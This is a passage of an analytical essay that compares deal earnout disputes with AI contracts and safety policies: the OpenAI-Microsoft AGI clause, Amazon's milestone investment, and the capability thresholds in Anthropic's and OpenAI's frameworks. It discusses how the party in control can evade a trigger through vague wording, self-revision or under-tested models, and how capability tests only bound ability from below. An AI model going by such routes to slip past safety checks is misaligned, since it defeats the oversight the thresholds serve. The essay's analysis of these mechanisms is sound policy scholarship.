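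The total is uncertain. Inven Global's *KRAFTON's Q2 Review* reports that Krafton recorded an expense of about 359.5 billion won, or $250 million at the exchange rate it used. Krafton's report does not name the business concerned, so the match suggests a connection but does not prove it.

As late as 9 June, A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026) described the second phase as still to come. The settlement therefore left open whether Krafton broke the anti-avoidance promise. An answer to that question would have helped other drafters most.

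Sceptics can find considerable support in this dispute. The contract protected the sellers about as clearly as a contract can, and a senior colleague warned Kim that dismissals probably would not help. Krafton went ahead with them anyway, and by the end none of the three leaders was running the studio.

### The drafters' reply

Supporters of careful drafting read the same case differently. The sellers' lawyers addressed Krafton's incentive to delay by letting people who would gain from launching decide the launch dates. Ryan Bubb, an expert witness, testified that this control clause was the "principal feature" protecting the sellers because Krafton could benefit from holding games back.

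The clause did not stop Krafton, but it made the case much easier to decide. In the J&J case, the court had to judge whether a large company had tried hard enough over several years, and Fortis waited more than five years for a final judgment. In the Krafton case, the court had to decide who was entitled to run the studio and whether anything had ended that right. Fortis got its order eight months after suing, following a three-day trial.

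The word "intentional" also mattered. Will observed that "dishonesty" alone could cover lesser conduct, such as a breach of trust. Without "intentional", the copied files might have given Krafton its cause for dismissal, and the sellers could have lost control of the studio.

In the law firm article *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger rank specific performance clauses among the most valuable protections sellers can negotiate. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Time Back on the Clock* (2026), expects courts to generally enforce control rights like Gill's, even when the two sides are on bad terms.

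The remedy may also have made the breach expensive. If Krafton settled for about $250 million, it paid some $58 million more than its base forecast for an August 2025 launch. Damages based on that forecast could not have reflected the game's later success. The sellers were lucky, since they would have borne the loss if the game had flopped in 2026.

However, giving sellers control shifts the temptation to them. Unknown Worlds' former owners stood to receive $3.12 for a dollar of revenue that arrived before the deadline and nothing for a dollar that arrived after it, which gave them a strong reason to release a game too soon. Krafton accused them of doing that. Will doubted that the accusation was sincere, but held that the decision to release the game belonged to Gill, whatever state it was in.

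The drafters' reply also depends on someone else holding control. Unknown Worlds had three people who knew the business, wanted the milestone met and could go to court through Fortis. An AI developer that tests its own models has no such people inside the company, and it can usually amend its own policy. Copying the wording of the Krafton contract would achieve little unless somebody outside the developer's management also had the right to start a test or delay a release.

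### What the payment figures show

If buyers always found a way out, as sceptics claim, very few earnouts would pay anything. The most useful figures on this are in SRS Acquiom's 2026 summary, which covers what sellers eventually received as well as how common earnouts are.

| | Outside the life sciences | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 deals with earnouts, closed from 2021 to mid-2024 | Nearly 350 deals closed since 2008 |
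| How often something was paid | 59% of deals | 22% of milestones that had come due |
| Share of the maximum paid | 21% to date | 19% for milestones that had come due |

Buyers usually run the business after a sale, yet they paid at least part of the earnout in 59 percent of these deals, which is evidence against the strongest version of the sceptics' view. The two percentages in that row aren't comparable, because one is a share of deals and the other is a share of milestones, and a deal with eight milestones may pay out on only one of them.

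The 21 percent figure makes sellers' results look worse than they are, because it compares payments so far with the most that buyers could owe. Some of the deals had closed only recently, so part of the money may not have come due. A low figure also doesn't show that buyers cheated. In the earlier medical device example, the buyer put the chance of approval at 30 percent. If buyers' forecasts are often more accurate than sellers', payouts would be low even when buyers deal honestly.

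Payments also varied with deal size. Among deals that paid something, the median payment was 43 cents on the dollar where the upfront price was $50 million or less, and 67 cents where it was higher. Buyers of small companies may interfere more, or small companies may be harder to forecast, and the figures fit either explanation.

SRS Acquiom also has a commercial reason to present earnouts as risky. Its business is representing former owners, and SRS sued on their behalf in the Astellas and Alexion cases. This work gives it access to payment records that few others see, but sellers who hire a professional representative may differ from those who don't. More importantly, the summary does not report how many earnouts led to a dispute or a renegotiation, so it can't show whether any particular clause made either less likely.

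### Why court cases can't show which clauses work

Court opinions can't fill that gap, since we know about every contract discussed so far mainly because the parties fell out. French (2026) remarks in *Buyer Bets on ChatGPT, Suffers Embarrassing Loss* that if Krafton had simply paid, "none of us ever hear about it".

Looking only at published opinions can make a good clause look bad. Suppose 1,000 earnouts with exact definitions lead to 20 disputes, and 1,000 with vague definitions lead to 60. A judge can often interpret exact words without a trial, so suppose half of the disputes over exact definitions end in a published opinion. Trials over vague words are expensive, so suppose nine in ten of the disputes over vague definitions settle and the rest end in published opinions. There would then be ten opinions about exact definitions and six about vague ones. Somebody who read only the opinions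 would conclude that exact definitions cause more disputes, although in this example they prevent two-thirds of them.

Lawyers also tend to draft more carefully when they expect a dispute. Suppose an ordinary deal has a 2 percent chance of a dispute and a deal with an extreme formula like Krafton's has a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that a strong control clause halves the risk, but lawyers negotiate one only in the riskier deals. Disputes would then follow 10 percent of the deals with the clause and 2 percent of those without it, which would wrongly suggest that the clause makes disputes five times as likely.

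Counting missed milestones wouldn't solve the problem, because a milestone can be missed without a dispute. Most drugs fail for scientific reasons, and their former owners may accept that without complaint. A payment doesn't prove there was no dispute either, since Krafton agreed to pay only after a trial and a court order.

The sceptics' evidence has the same weakness, because their best examples come from lawsuits, where buyers who behaved badly are bound to be overrepresented. Krafton shows that a clear contract can fail to deter a determined buyer, but not how many other buyers read a similar clause and decided not to interfere with the business.

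To test whether control and incentives cause the disputes whatever the wording, researchers would need to choose a sample of earnouts at signing, before the outcomes were known. They would record the clauses, the size of the payment, who controlled the business and what each side forecast. They would then follow every earnout to its end, whether that was payment, nonpayment without a dispute, renegotiation or a claim. Hoffman's collection of nearly 14,000 merger agreements shows that the contracts can be gathered. Outcomes are harder to get because most are private, but SRS Acquiom draws on more than 4,000 deals and could probably supply many of them.

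Researchers would still have to separate the effect of a clause from the effect of the kind of deal that tends to include it. They could compare similar deals drafted by law firms that use different standard forms, or deals signed just before and just after a ruling that changed a clause's legal effect.

The sceptics' theory would be easier to test, because if buyers hold results down to avoid paying, an unusual number of results should fall just short of the target. Without such interference, results would normally land slightly below an all-or-nothing target about as often as slightly above it. The buyer of ControlByNet reported revenue about 6 percent below its target, which proves nothing by itself. If several hundred such figures included far more near misses than narrow successes, that would be strong evidence that buyers were holding results down.

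## The OpenAI and Microsoft contract that turned on reaching AGI

At least one large commercial contract has already depended on how capable an AI system becomes. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received a licence to sell products based on its technology. The licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people at most kinds of work. If OpenAI reached it, Microsoft's commercial rights would end. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) follows the companies' descriptions of this clause until April 2026, when it seems to have disappeared.

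The incentives were the reverse of those in an earnout, where the seller worries that the buyer will avoid the milestone. OpenAI controlled the research and stood to gain from reaching AGI, so Microsoft had to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Under a safety policy, OpenAI is in the position of an earnout's buyer, because crossing a capability threshold burdens it. OpenAI could therefore have reason to tell Microsoft that a model was AGI while telling the public that the same model was below a safety threshold.

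### What AGI would have changed

The clearest public account of the stakes dates from October 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract. The table uses the terms OpenAI (2025) announced.

| Subject | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Microsoft's alone | Continues through 2032, even for models built after AGI, but no longer exclusive |
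| Confidential research methods | Microsoft has rights to them | Rights end (they would end after 2030 anyway) |
| Developers' paid access to OpenAI's models | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Azure loses its exclusivity |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI owes it to Microsoft | The agreement ends |

These consequences were already milder than those of 2019, because Microsoft would now keep its licence for years after AGI. But the companies had not made the trigger any clearer.

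A lot of money still depended on when AGI was verified. The revenue share was 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI took in $40 billion a year, it would owe Microsoft $8 billion a year. In the announcement, Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until" AGI, but the revenue share lasted until a panel of experts verified AGI. If the panel took six months, OpenAI would owe another $4 billion for a period in which Microsoft's exclusive rights had arguably ended. The companies did not publish the contract, which may have dealt with this gap.

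### From the Charter to a profit test

*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the companies' 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its mission from April 2018, is almost the same. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

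The contract therefore defined the event but not how to measure it. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose office work makes up 40 percent of jobs but 60 percent of wages. A system that outperformed every office worker and could do nothing else would be AGI if the parties counted wages, but not if they counted jobs. Which work is "economically valuable" can also change, because work that software does cheaply soon sells for little.

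The contract also changed the Charter's "systems" to "a system". Read literally, "a system" would exclude a collection of specialised models that outperformed people at most work only when combined. Astellas avoided two milestone payments because of the word "the", so a lawyer could have argued for this literal reading.

Microsoft may have accepted such loose wording because AGI seemed remote and it did not expect to make or lose much money on the clause. The technology news site GeekWire, drawing on court documents, quotes Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, who had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected the money to come mainly from Azure.

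In 2023, after Microsoft had invested far more money, the companies reportedly agreed on a financial threshold for AGI. The Information reported in 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft was one of those investors. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed for a return close to that total on about $13 billion invested.

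The profit threshold makes sense as a commercial term, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI had technology good enough to repay its investors in full. But profit depends on prices, competitors and the cost of computing as well as on ability. A merely useful model could earn $100 billion if enough people paid for it, even if a price war kept a far more capable one from earning much. A safety policy could not use profit as its threshold, since a model might help someone make a biological weapon without earning anything from it.

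The test was also harder to measure than the figure suggests. An accountant can calculate what OpenAI has earned, but the reported wording referred to what its systems were *able* to earn. Somebody would have had to forecast years of sales and costs, and the two companies would have had opposing interests in how high that forecast was.

### A panel without a published standard

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would "now" verify the declaration, which implies that no outside party had that role before. Microsoft was in a good position to ask for this because OpenAI wanted to restructure as a more conventional company, and a Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change, as GeekWire reports.

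The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, which was the main danger, but not against a late one, because as announced it would act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. This gap hardly mattered while OpenAI wanted to reach AGI. In a safety policy, though, the same arrangement would let a developer avoid the panel's review by never making a declaration.

Neither company published the panel's membership or criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. The panel's review resembled expert determination, but an accountant in an earnout dispute usually has a schedule to follow. Independent experts given only the Charter's definition would have had to decide for themselves between jobs and wages, and the losing company could have argued that they had rewritten the contract.

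The October agreement also applied a measurable stand-in to Microsoft's own research. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, the models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI said only that the limits were well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. Engineers can measure computing power before a model exists, but not profit or ability. But as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models within the same limit.

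On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure investors and customers that a new deal with Amazon changed nothing between them. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, which meant the clause was still in force. It did not disclose the definition. Outsiders knew of the Charter's wording and the reported profit test, but a model could meet one and fail the other, and the statement did not resolve that conflict.

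### Dates and a cap in place of the trigger

Two months later the companies changed the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032, but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share.

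Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both concluded that the AGI clause was dead, which is right for the revenue share and the exclusive rights. But Microsoft's rights to research methods and the limits on computing power, which both depended on AGI in October, may have survived. The April announcement does not mention either of them, and it never mentions AGI by name.

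With dates and a cap, nobody has to judge whether a model is AGI. The parties have not published the size of the cap, and they can still disagree about which revenue counts, but that is an ordinary accounting question. The disadvantage is that the payments no longer depend on what the technology can do. Two companies dividing money can accept that, but a developer can't replace a capability threshold for safeguards with a date, because nobody knows in advance when the safeguards will be needed.

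### Amazon's $35 billion

Under a deal announced in February, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI on 31 March and a further $35 billion later. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors, lists two events that would oblige it to pay the $35 billion: OpenAI "meeting specified milestones" and a listing of OpenAI's shares in the United States. Amazon could also choose to pay earlier.

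Under the contract filed with that notice, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon of a "Mandatory Funding Event", and Amazon then had five business days to pay. If OpenAI gave notice late, Amazon got an extra day for each day of delay. The commitment would expire no later than the end of 2028. Either company could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for specific performance, and damages could not exceed the unpaid amount unless there was fraud or wilful misconduct.

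However, Amazon redacted the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event as private and "not material", although that definition determined when $35 billion would fall due. Amazon also redacted the definition of a "Specified Event", which appears in the list of conditions for its payment. Outsiders can therefore see how quickly Amazon had to pay, but not what OpenAI had to achieve or who would decide whether it had.

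The filing confirms that a listing would have triggered the payment, but it does not mention AGI. The AGI condition comes from The Information, which cited three people and reported before the companies signed that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. The report was right about the listing, which gives some reason to believe it about AGI, but the terms were still under negotiation at the time.

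Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to deny that Amazon's contract had an AGI milestone. He told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But an AGI milestone in that contract would have triggered a payment rather than ended the deal, so his remark could be true whether or not the contract had one.

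The question no longer has any practical effect. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon disclosed in a filing of 31 July 2026 that it had paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain the payment. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* relays a Financial Times report that the required technical breakthrough had not occurred either. Amazon had agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. If the Financial Times report is correct, Amazon used its right to buy early, and nobody had to decide whether OpenAI had reached the milestone.

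### Why the companies dropped the AGI trigger

One explanation is that the companies could not define AGI precisely enough for a contract with so much money at stake. The Decoder reports that before the October agreement, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" and his Microsoft counterpart, Satya Nadella, had called a self-awarded AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also written in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which makes it a poor choice for a single event that ends a contract.

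The timing points more towards commercial interests. Despite those remarks, the companies built the October agreement around AGI and reaffirmed it in February. AGI was no harder to define two months later, but OpenAI now had a large deal with Amazon, and Microsoft had considered legal action over it, according to the Financial Times report. Microsoft also had its own reasons to loosen the relationship. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, which worried some investors, and one of the analysts Foley quotes thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working with its rival Anthropic. The April agreement also changed many terms unrelated to defining AGI, including who could sell OpenAI's products.

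A rough calculation shows how the two explanations might fit together. Suppose OpenAI would owe Microsoft $40 billion by 2030 without AGI, but only $20 billion if the panel verified AGI halfway through. OpenAI puts the chance of that at 50 percent, and Microsoft puts it at 10 percent. OpenAI then expects to pay 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40, or $30 billion, while Microsoft expects to receive 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 40, or $38 billion. No fixed sum suits both, for the same reason that no flat price suited the buyer and seller of the medical device. To remove the trigger, the companies would have to find $8 billion of value elsewhere.

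Bad drafting could make up the $8 billion if each side expected a fight over the panel's verdict to cost it at least $4 billion in fees, delay and lost business. They could then agree on $34 billion. Those costs would be high for a dispute, but they are less far-fetched when the verdict would also decide who can sell the technology. The freedom to sell through Amazon could make up the $8 billion more easily, particularly if a $35 billion investment depended on it, as it apparently did.

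The companies have not fully explained why they dropped the AGI trigger in April 2026. OpenAI cited simplicity, flexibility and "greater predictability", which fits both a commercial motive and a concern about the definition. Commercial interests probably explain the timing, and the weak definition helps explain why the companies replaced the trigger with dates instead of trying to define AGI again. The definition had been just as weak in 2019, but a vague trigger causes few problems while both sides think it is unlikely to be met.

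## How AI developers' capability thresholds are worded now

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace a vague trigger with dates and a cap. A developer that promises safeguards can't do that, so Anthropic has kept rewording its triggers. It has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's website still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

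### Three thresholds, part by part

The table divides three thresholds into the six parts of a trigger. The biological and AI research thresholds come from version 3.4. The cyber threshold is the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework, as summarised in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI published it in September 2026, when it announced that its Astra model was the first to reach that level.

| Part | Biological (Anthropic) | Cyber (OpenAI) | AI research (Anthropic) |
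|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits new chemical and biological weapons | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or automation has brought "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress |
| Measurement | No fixed test | OpenAI's evaluations and other evidence | No fixed test, but a doubled rate of progress against two baselines |
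| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Consequence | Safeguards at least as strong as the existing ones, covering more uses | Stronger safeguards | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments |
| Duty of conduct | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Tighter monitoring and security, which OpenAI began on early evidence | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
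| Rule for change | The board approves, after consulting a trust that appoints directors | OpenAI revises its own framework | The board approves, after consulting the trust |

The biological event is the best drafted of the three. It covers work that would otherwise require a well-resourced team to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain that "small number" means something like hundreds, that the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that date, the comparison would shift as people came to rely on better models.

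Anthropic rewrote its weapons threshold in May 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had covered models that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording requires more of the model, which must now substitute for a scarce expert, but the weapon only has to be capable of doing as much damage as COVID-19.

OpenAI's summary counts what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so a model that achieves little unaided can still meet the threshold. The words "many" and "well-protected" are still open to argument. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. The same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.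 In an earnout, the buyer could not rewrite a milestone without the seller's agreement while a product was about to reach it. OpenAI did not use the rewrite to avoid the threshold, since it declared the threshold met two weeks later.

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyber attacks. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed them as a capability to investigate but set no threshold. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test for them.

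### From fixed tests to judgement

Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its first policy had more of a measurement protocol, with tests specified in advance, a three-month interval between them, and figures such as 1 percent of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer.

Because those rules were exact, Anthropic could see where it had fallen short. In a review after the first year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and replaced the two figures with general requirements, such as matching the effort a likely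 adversary would put into elicitation.

Anthropic had sensible reasons for using vaguer terms. Rushing made tests worse, methods went out of date, and nobody could calculate the right buffer with confidence. Scott and Triantis also prefer vague terms when the right measure depends on later events, but they expect a judge to apply the term afterwards. Here the developer applies it, and an outsider can't check a standard like "match an adversary's effort" as easily as a figure like 1 percent.

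Version 2.2 partly made up for this by placing the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. Like the skipped-phase clause in the Astellas contract, this rule kept the party in control from benefiting when a test was missing or unclear. The current AI research threshold, by contrast, takes effect "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds, so an uncertain result leaves it unmet.

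### How the AI research threshold changed

Anthropic added this threshold in version 2.0 because AI that speeds up AI development could outpace the company's ability to assess other risks. It has reworded the threshold several times since.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Lower level: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Higher level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
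| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model able to fit "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or Anthropic would "observe or expect" twice the progress it would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI |

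On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower level in version 2.2, but said that ruling that out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it dropped that level in version 3.0.

The new wording lasted 37 days. Readers noticed that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) chose the first meaning and gave an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples, and so does algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of the same computing power. Together they produce a ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Two normal years produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a year at double the rate must also produce an 81-fold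 improvement, not an 18-fold one (2 × 9).

Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, and this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. The supply of chips doesn't change, so computing power still grows threefold. Combined progress for the year is 3 × 9, or 27-fold, compared with ninefold in a normal year. That equals one and a half normal years of progress (9^1.5 = 27), so the company would have met its threshold under the productivity reading but missed it under the reading based on overall progress.

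Anthropic told readers that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, although the document's changelog mentions "some substantive changes". One that deserved more attention was to the baseline for measuring progress. Version 3.1 replaced version 3.0's historical period, 2018 to 2024, which outsiders can study, with the rate of progress Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. The judge in the Cephalon case faced a similar difficulty in having to imagine what a hypothetical drug company would have done.

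Version 3.4 restored a historical comparison as an additional condition. Suppose the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed significantly was 1.0, and that progress would now have slowed to 0.6 without AI but is 1.2 with it. That is double the rate expected without AI, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1. Version 3.4 would also require the pace to reach 2.0, double the earlier peak. Anthropic also replaced the requirement that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration with a requirement that it "seems likely to lead" to it.

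The company said it wanted to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up again. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, that cycle may not have begun. This is a fair reason, but the timing was awkward. The revision took effect on 8 July, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. An earnout buyer that narrowed a milestone a week before the measurement date could expect a lawsuit. But Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and four months later it declared the threshold met, so there is little sign that it was trying to escape the trigger.

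### Observed and expected ability

An earnout normally depends on something that has happened. When Krafton's finance team forecast a $191.8 million earnout, Krafton did not yet owe the money, because the studio still had to make the sales. Anthropic's threshold uses the words "observe or expect", so a forecast alone can meet it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a paragraph in the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released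 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

A forecast has an advantage when the evidence arrives late. If a developer needs nine months of results to be confident that progress has doubled, it will by then have made eighteen months' worth of normal progress without the extra safeguards. A court can add interest to a late earnout payment, but nothing comparable makes up for late safeguards.

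The drawback of "expect" is that it doesn't specify how likely the event must be or how soon it must happen. If a company's researchers see a 30 percent chance that progress will double within six months and an 80 percent chance that it will within two years, they could honestly say either that they expect it or that they don't. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts. A party's expectations can also serve its own interests. J&J, for example, wrote its milestones down to zero while Auris's engineers could still have met most of them.

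The November announcement also exposed a drafting gap. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a significantly redacted Risk Report if the report covers "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. But the second way to meet that threshold depends on the pace of progress, not on any particular model, so Anthropic could meet it without having a highly capable model. The company's plans for this threshold do include external review, but according to a footnote, they only summarise commitments made elsewhere. A buyer's lawyer would quickly find this gap, though nothing suggests that Anthropic will use it to avoid review, and METR has already reviewed part of one report.

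### Why Anthropic gave up "if this, then that"

In version 3.0, Anthropic moved away from conditional commitments, such as the promise to pause that Williams and Freund describe. It separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Its own plans became public goals on which it grades itself.

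When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it reported that the old approach had partly worked. The approach had led the company to build better filters against misuse, and the safeguards activated in May 2025 had proved affordable. But the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but the uncertain results persuaded few people.

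The other reasons concerned the consequences of crossing a threshold. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation, and the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

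Critics saw a company dropping a promise that had begun to hurt its business. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that the reasoning was sound and that nobody lied, but treats this as more worrying, because the commitment still "did not survive once it became a disadvantage". It notes that Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, twelve days before the new policy took effect. The timing is consistent with commercial pressure but doesn't prove that it caused the change.

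*Responsible scaling policy v3*, a forum post that gives its writer's personal views and not Anthropic's, says the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself more firmly.

That defence shows that Anthropic did not break its word, but it also supports most of what the critics say about the promise's value. A seller would place almost no value on a $40 million milestone that the buyer could cancel whenever it became inconvenient. Anthropic's policy was worth more than that, because it did produce the safeguards of 2025. Better definitions would have helped with the ambiguous biology results, but they would not have made the strictest safeguards cheaper or given Anthropic's competitors a reason to match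 them.

### Why laws use computing power and revenue

Legislators often regulate AI models by size instead of judging what the models can do. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53 both use the amount of computing used to train a model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal written mainly for the US government, does the same. Its rules would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

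An engineer can work out the number of operations before training begins. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second, so they reach 10^25 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An auditor can check the total against the company's records without judging the model's abilities. Computing power is also harder to hide than ability, because a developer can put little effort into a capability test but can't train the model without performing the operations.

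The revenue and spending figures limit the rules to very large developers and rely on accounts companies already keep. The spending test covers a company that uses its best models internally and sells little. "AI-derived" revenue may be harder to define. If AI improves a search engine's advertising, somebody has to decide how much of the advertising income counts. Two companies have already gone to court over what "recurring" revenue means.

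None of these figures measures danger. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, as in Anthropic's own example, a developer could in two years match a model that takes 10^25 operations today using about 1.1 × 10^24, a ninth of the computing power at which the rules apply. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. A company that earned $400 million a year and spent $900 million on research could also train a model with 10^26 operations and remain exempt, however dangerous the model was.

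Computing power therefore works better for deciding who has to test their models than for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's proposal mostly uses it to decide who has to test. A developer above the threshold would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk and publish the results, and an independent evaluator would examine the developer's conclusions. Setting the threshold too low would make some developers run unnecessary tests, but setting it too high could exempt a dangerous model from the required tests, which is why Anthropic wants a government agency to review the threshold at least once a year.

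## Whether a capability can be measured as reliably as a deal milestone

A rule that makes developers test their models helps only if the tests are accurate. Lawyers who favour exact definitions and those who favour a fixed method of measurement both assume that somebody can find out whether the event has happened. That is usually true of revenue or an FDA approval, but researchers disagree about whether it is true of an AI model's abilities.

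Optimists compare a capability test to the endpoint of a clinical trial, the result researchers agree in advance to measure. Two of the criteria in Alexion's contract had target figures, and Alexion conceded both in court. A developer could likewise specify the task, the tools, the spending limit, the number of attempts and what counts as success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, already tests hacking ability in a similar way. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and counts how often a model breaks in without human help. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest range, Zero Energy.

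Doubters reply that a test sets only a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails a task under one set of conditions might succeed under others. Tests also stop distinguishing between new models once they all score close to 100 percent. METR's researchers have come to share some of this doubt. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

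### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 22 percent of attempts. It would fail twelve attempts in a row about one time in twenty, so a tester who saw twelve failures could not confidently rule out such a model. An attacker who let it try ten times would have a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once. With a dangerous capability, a single success may be enough to cause harm, whereas a drug trial mostly measures the effect on the average patient.

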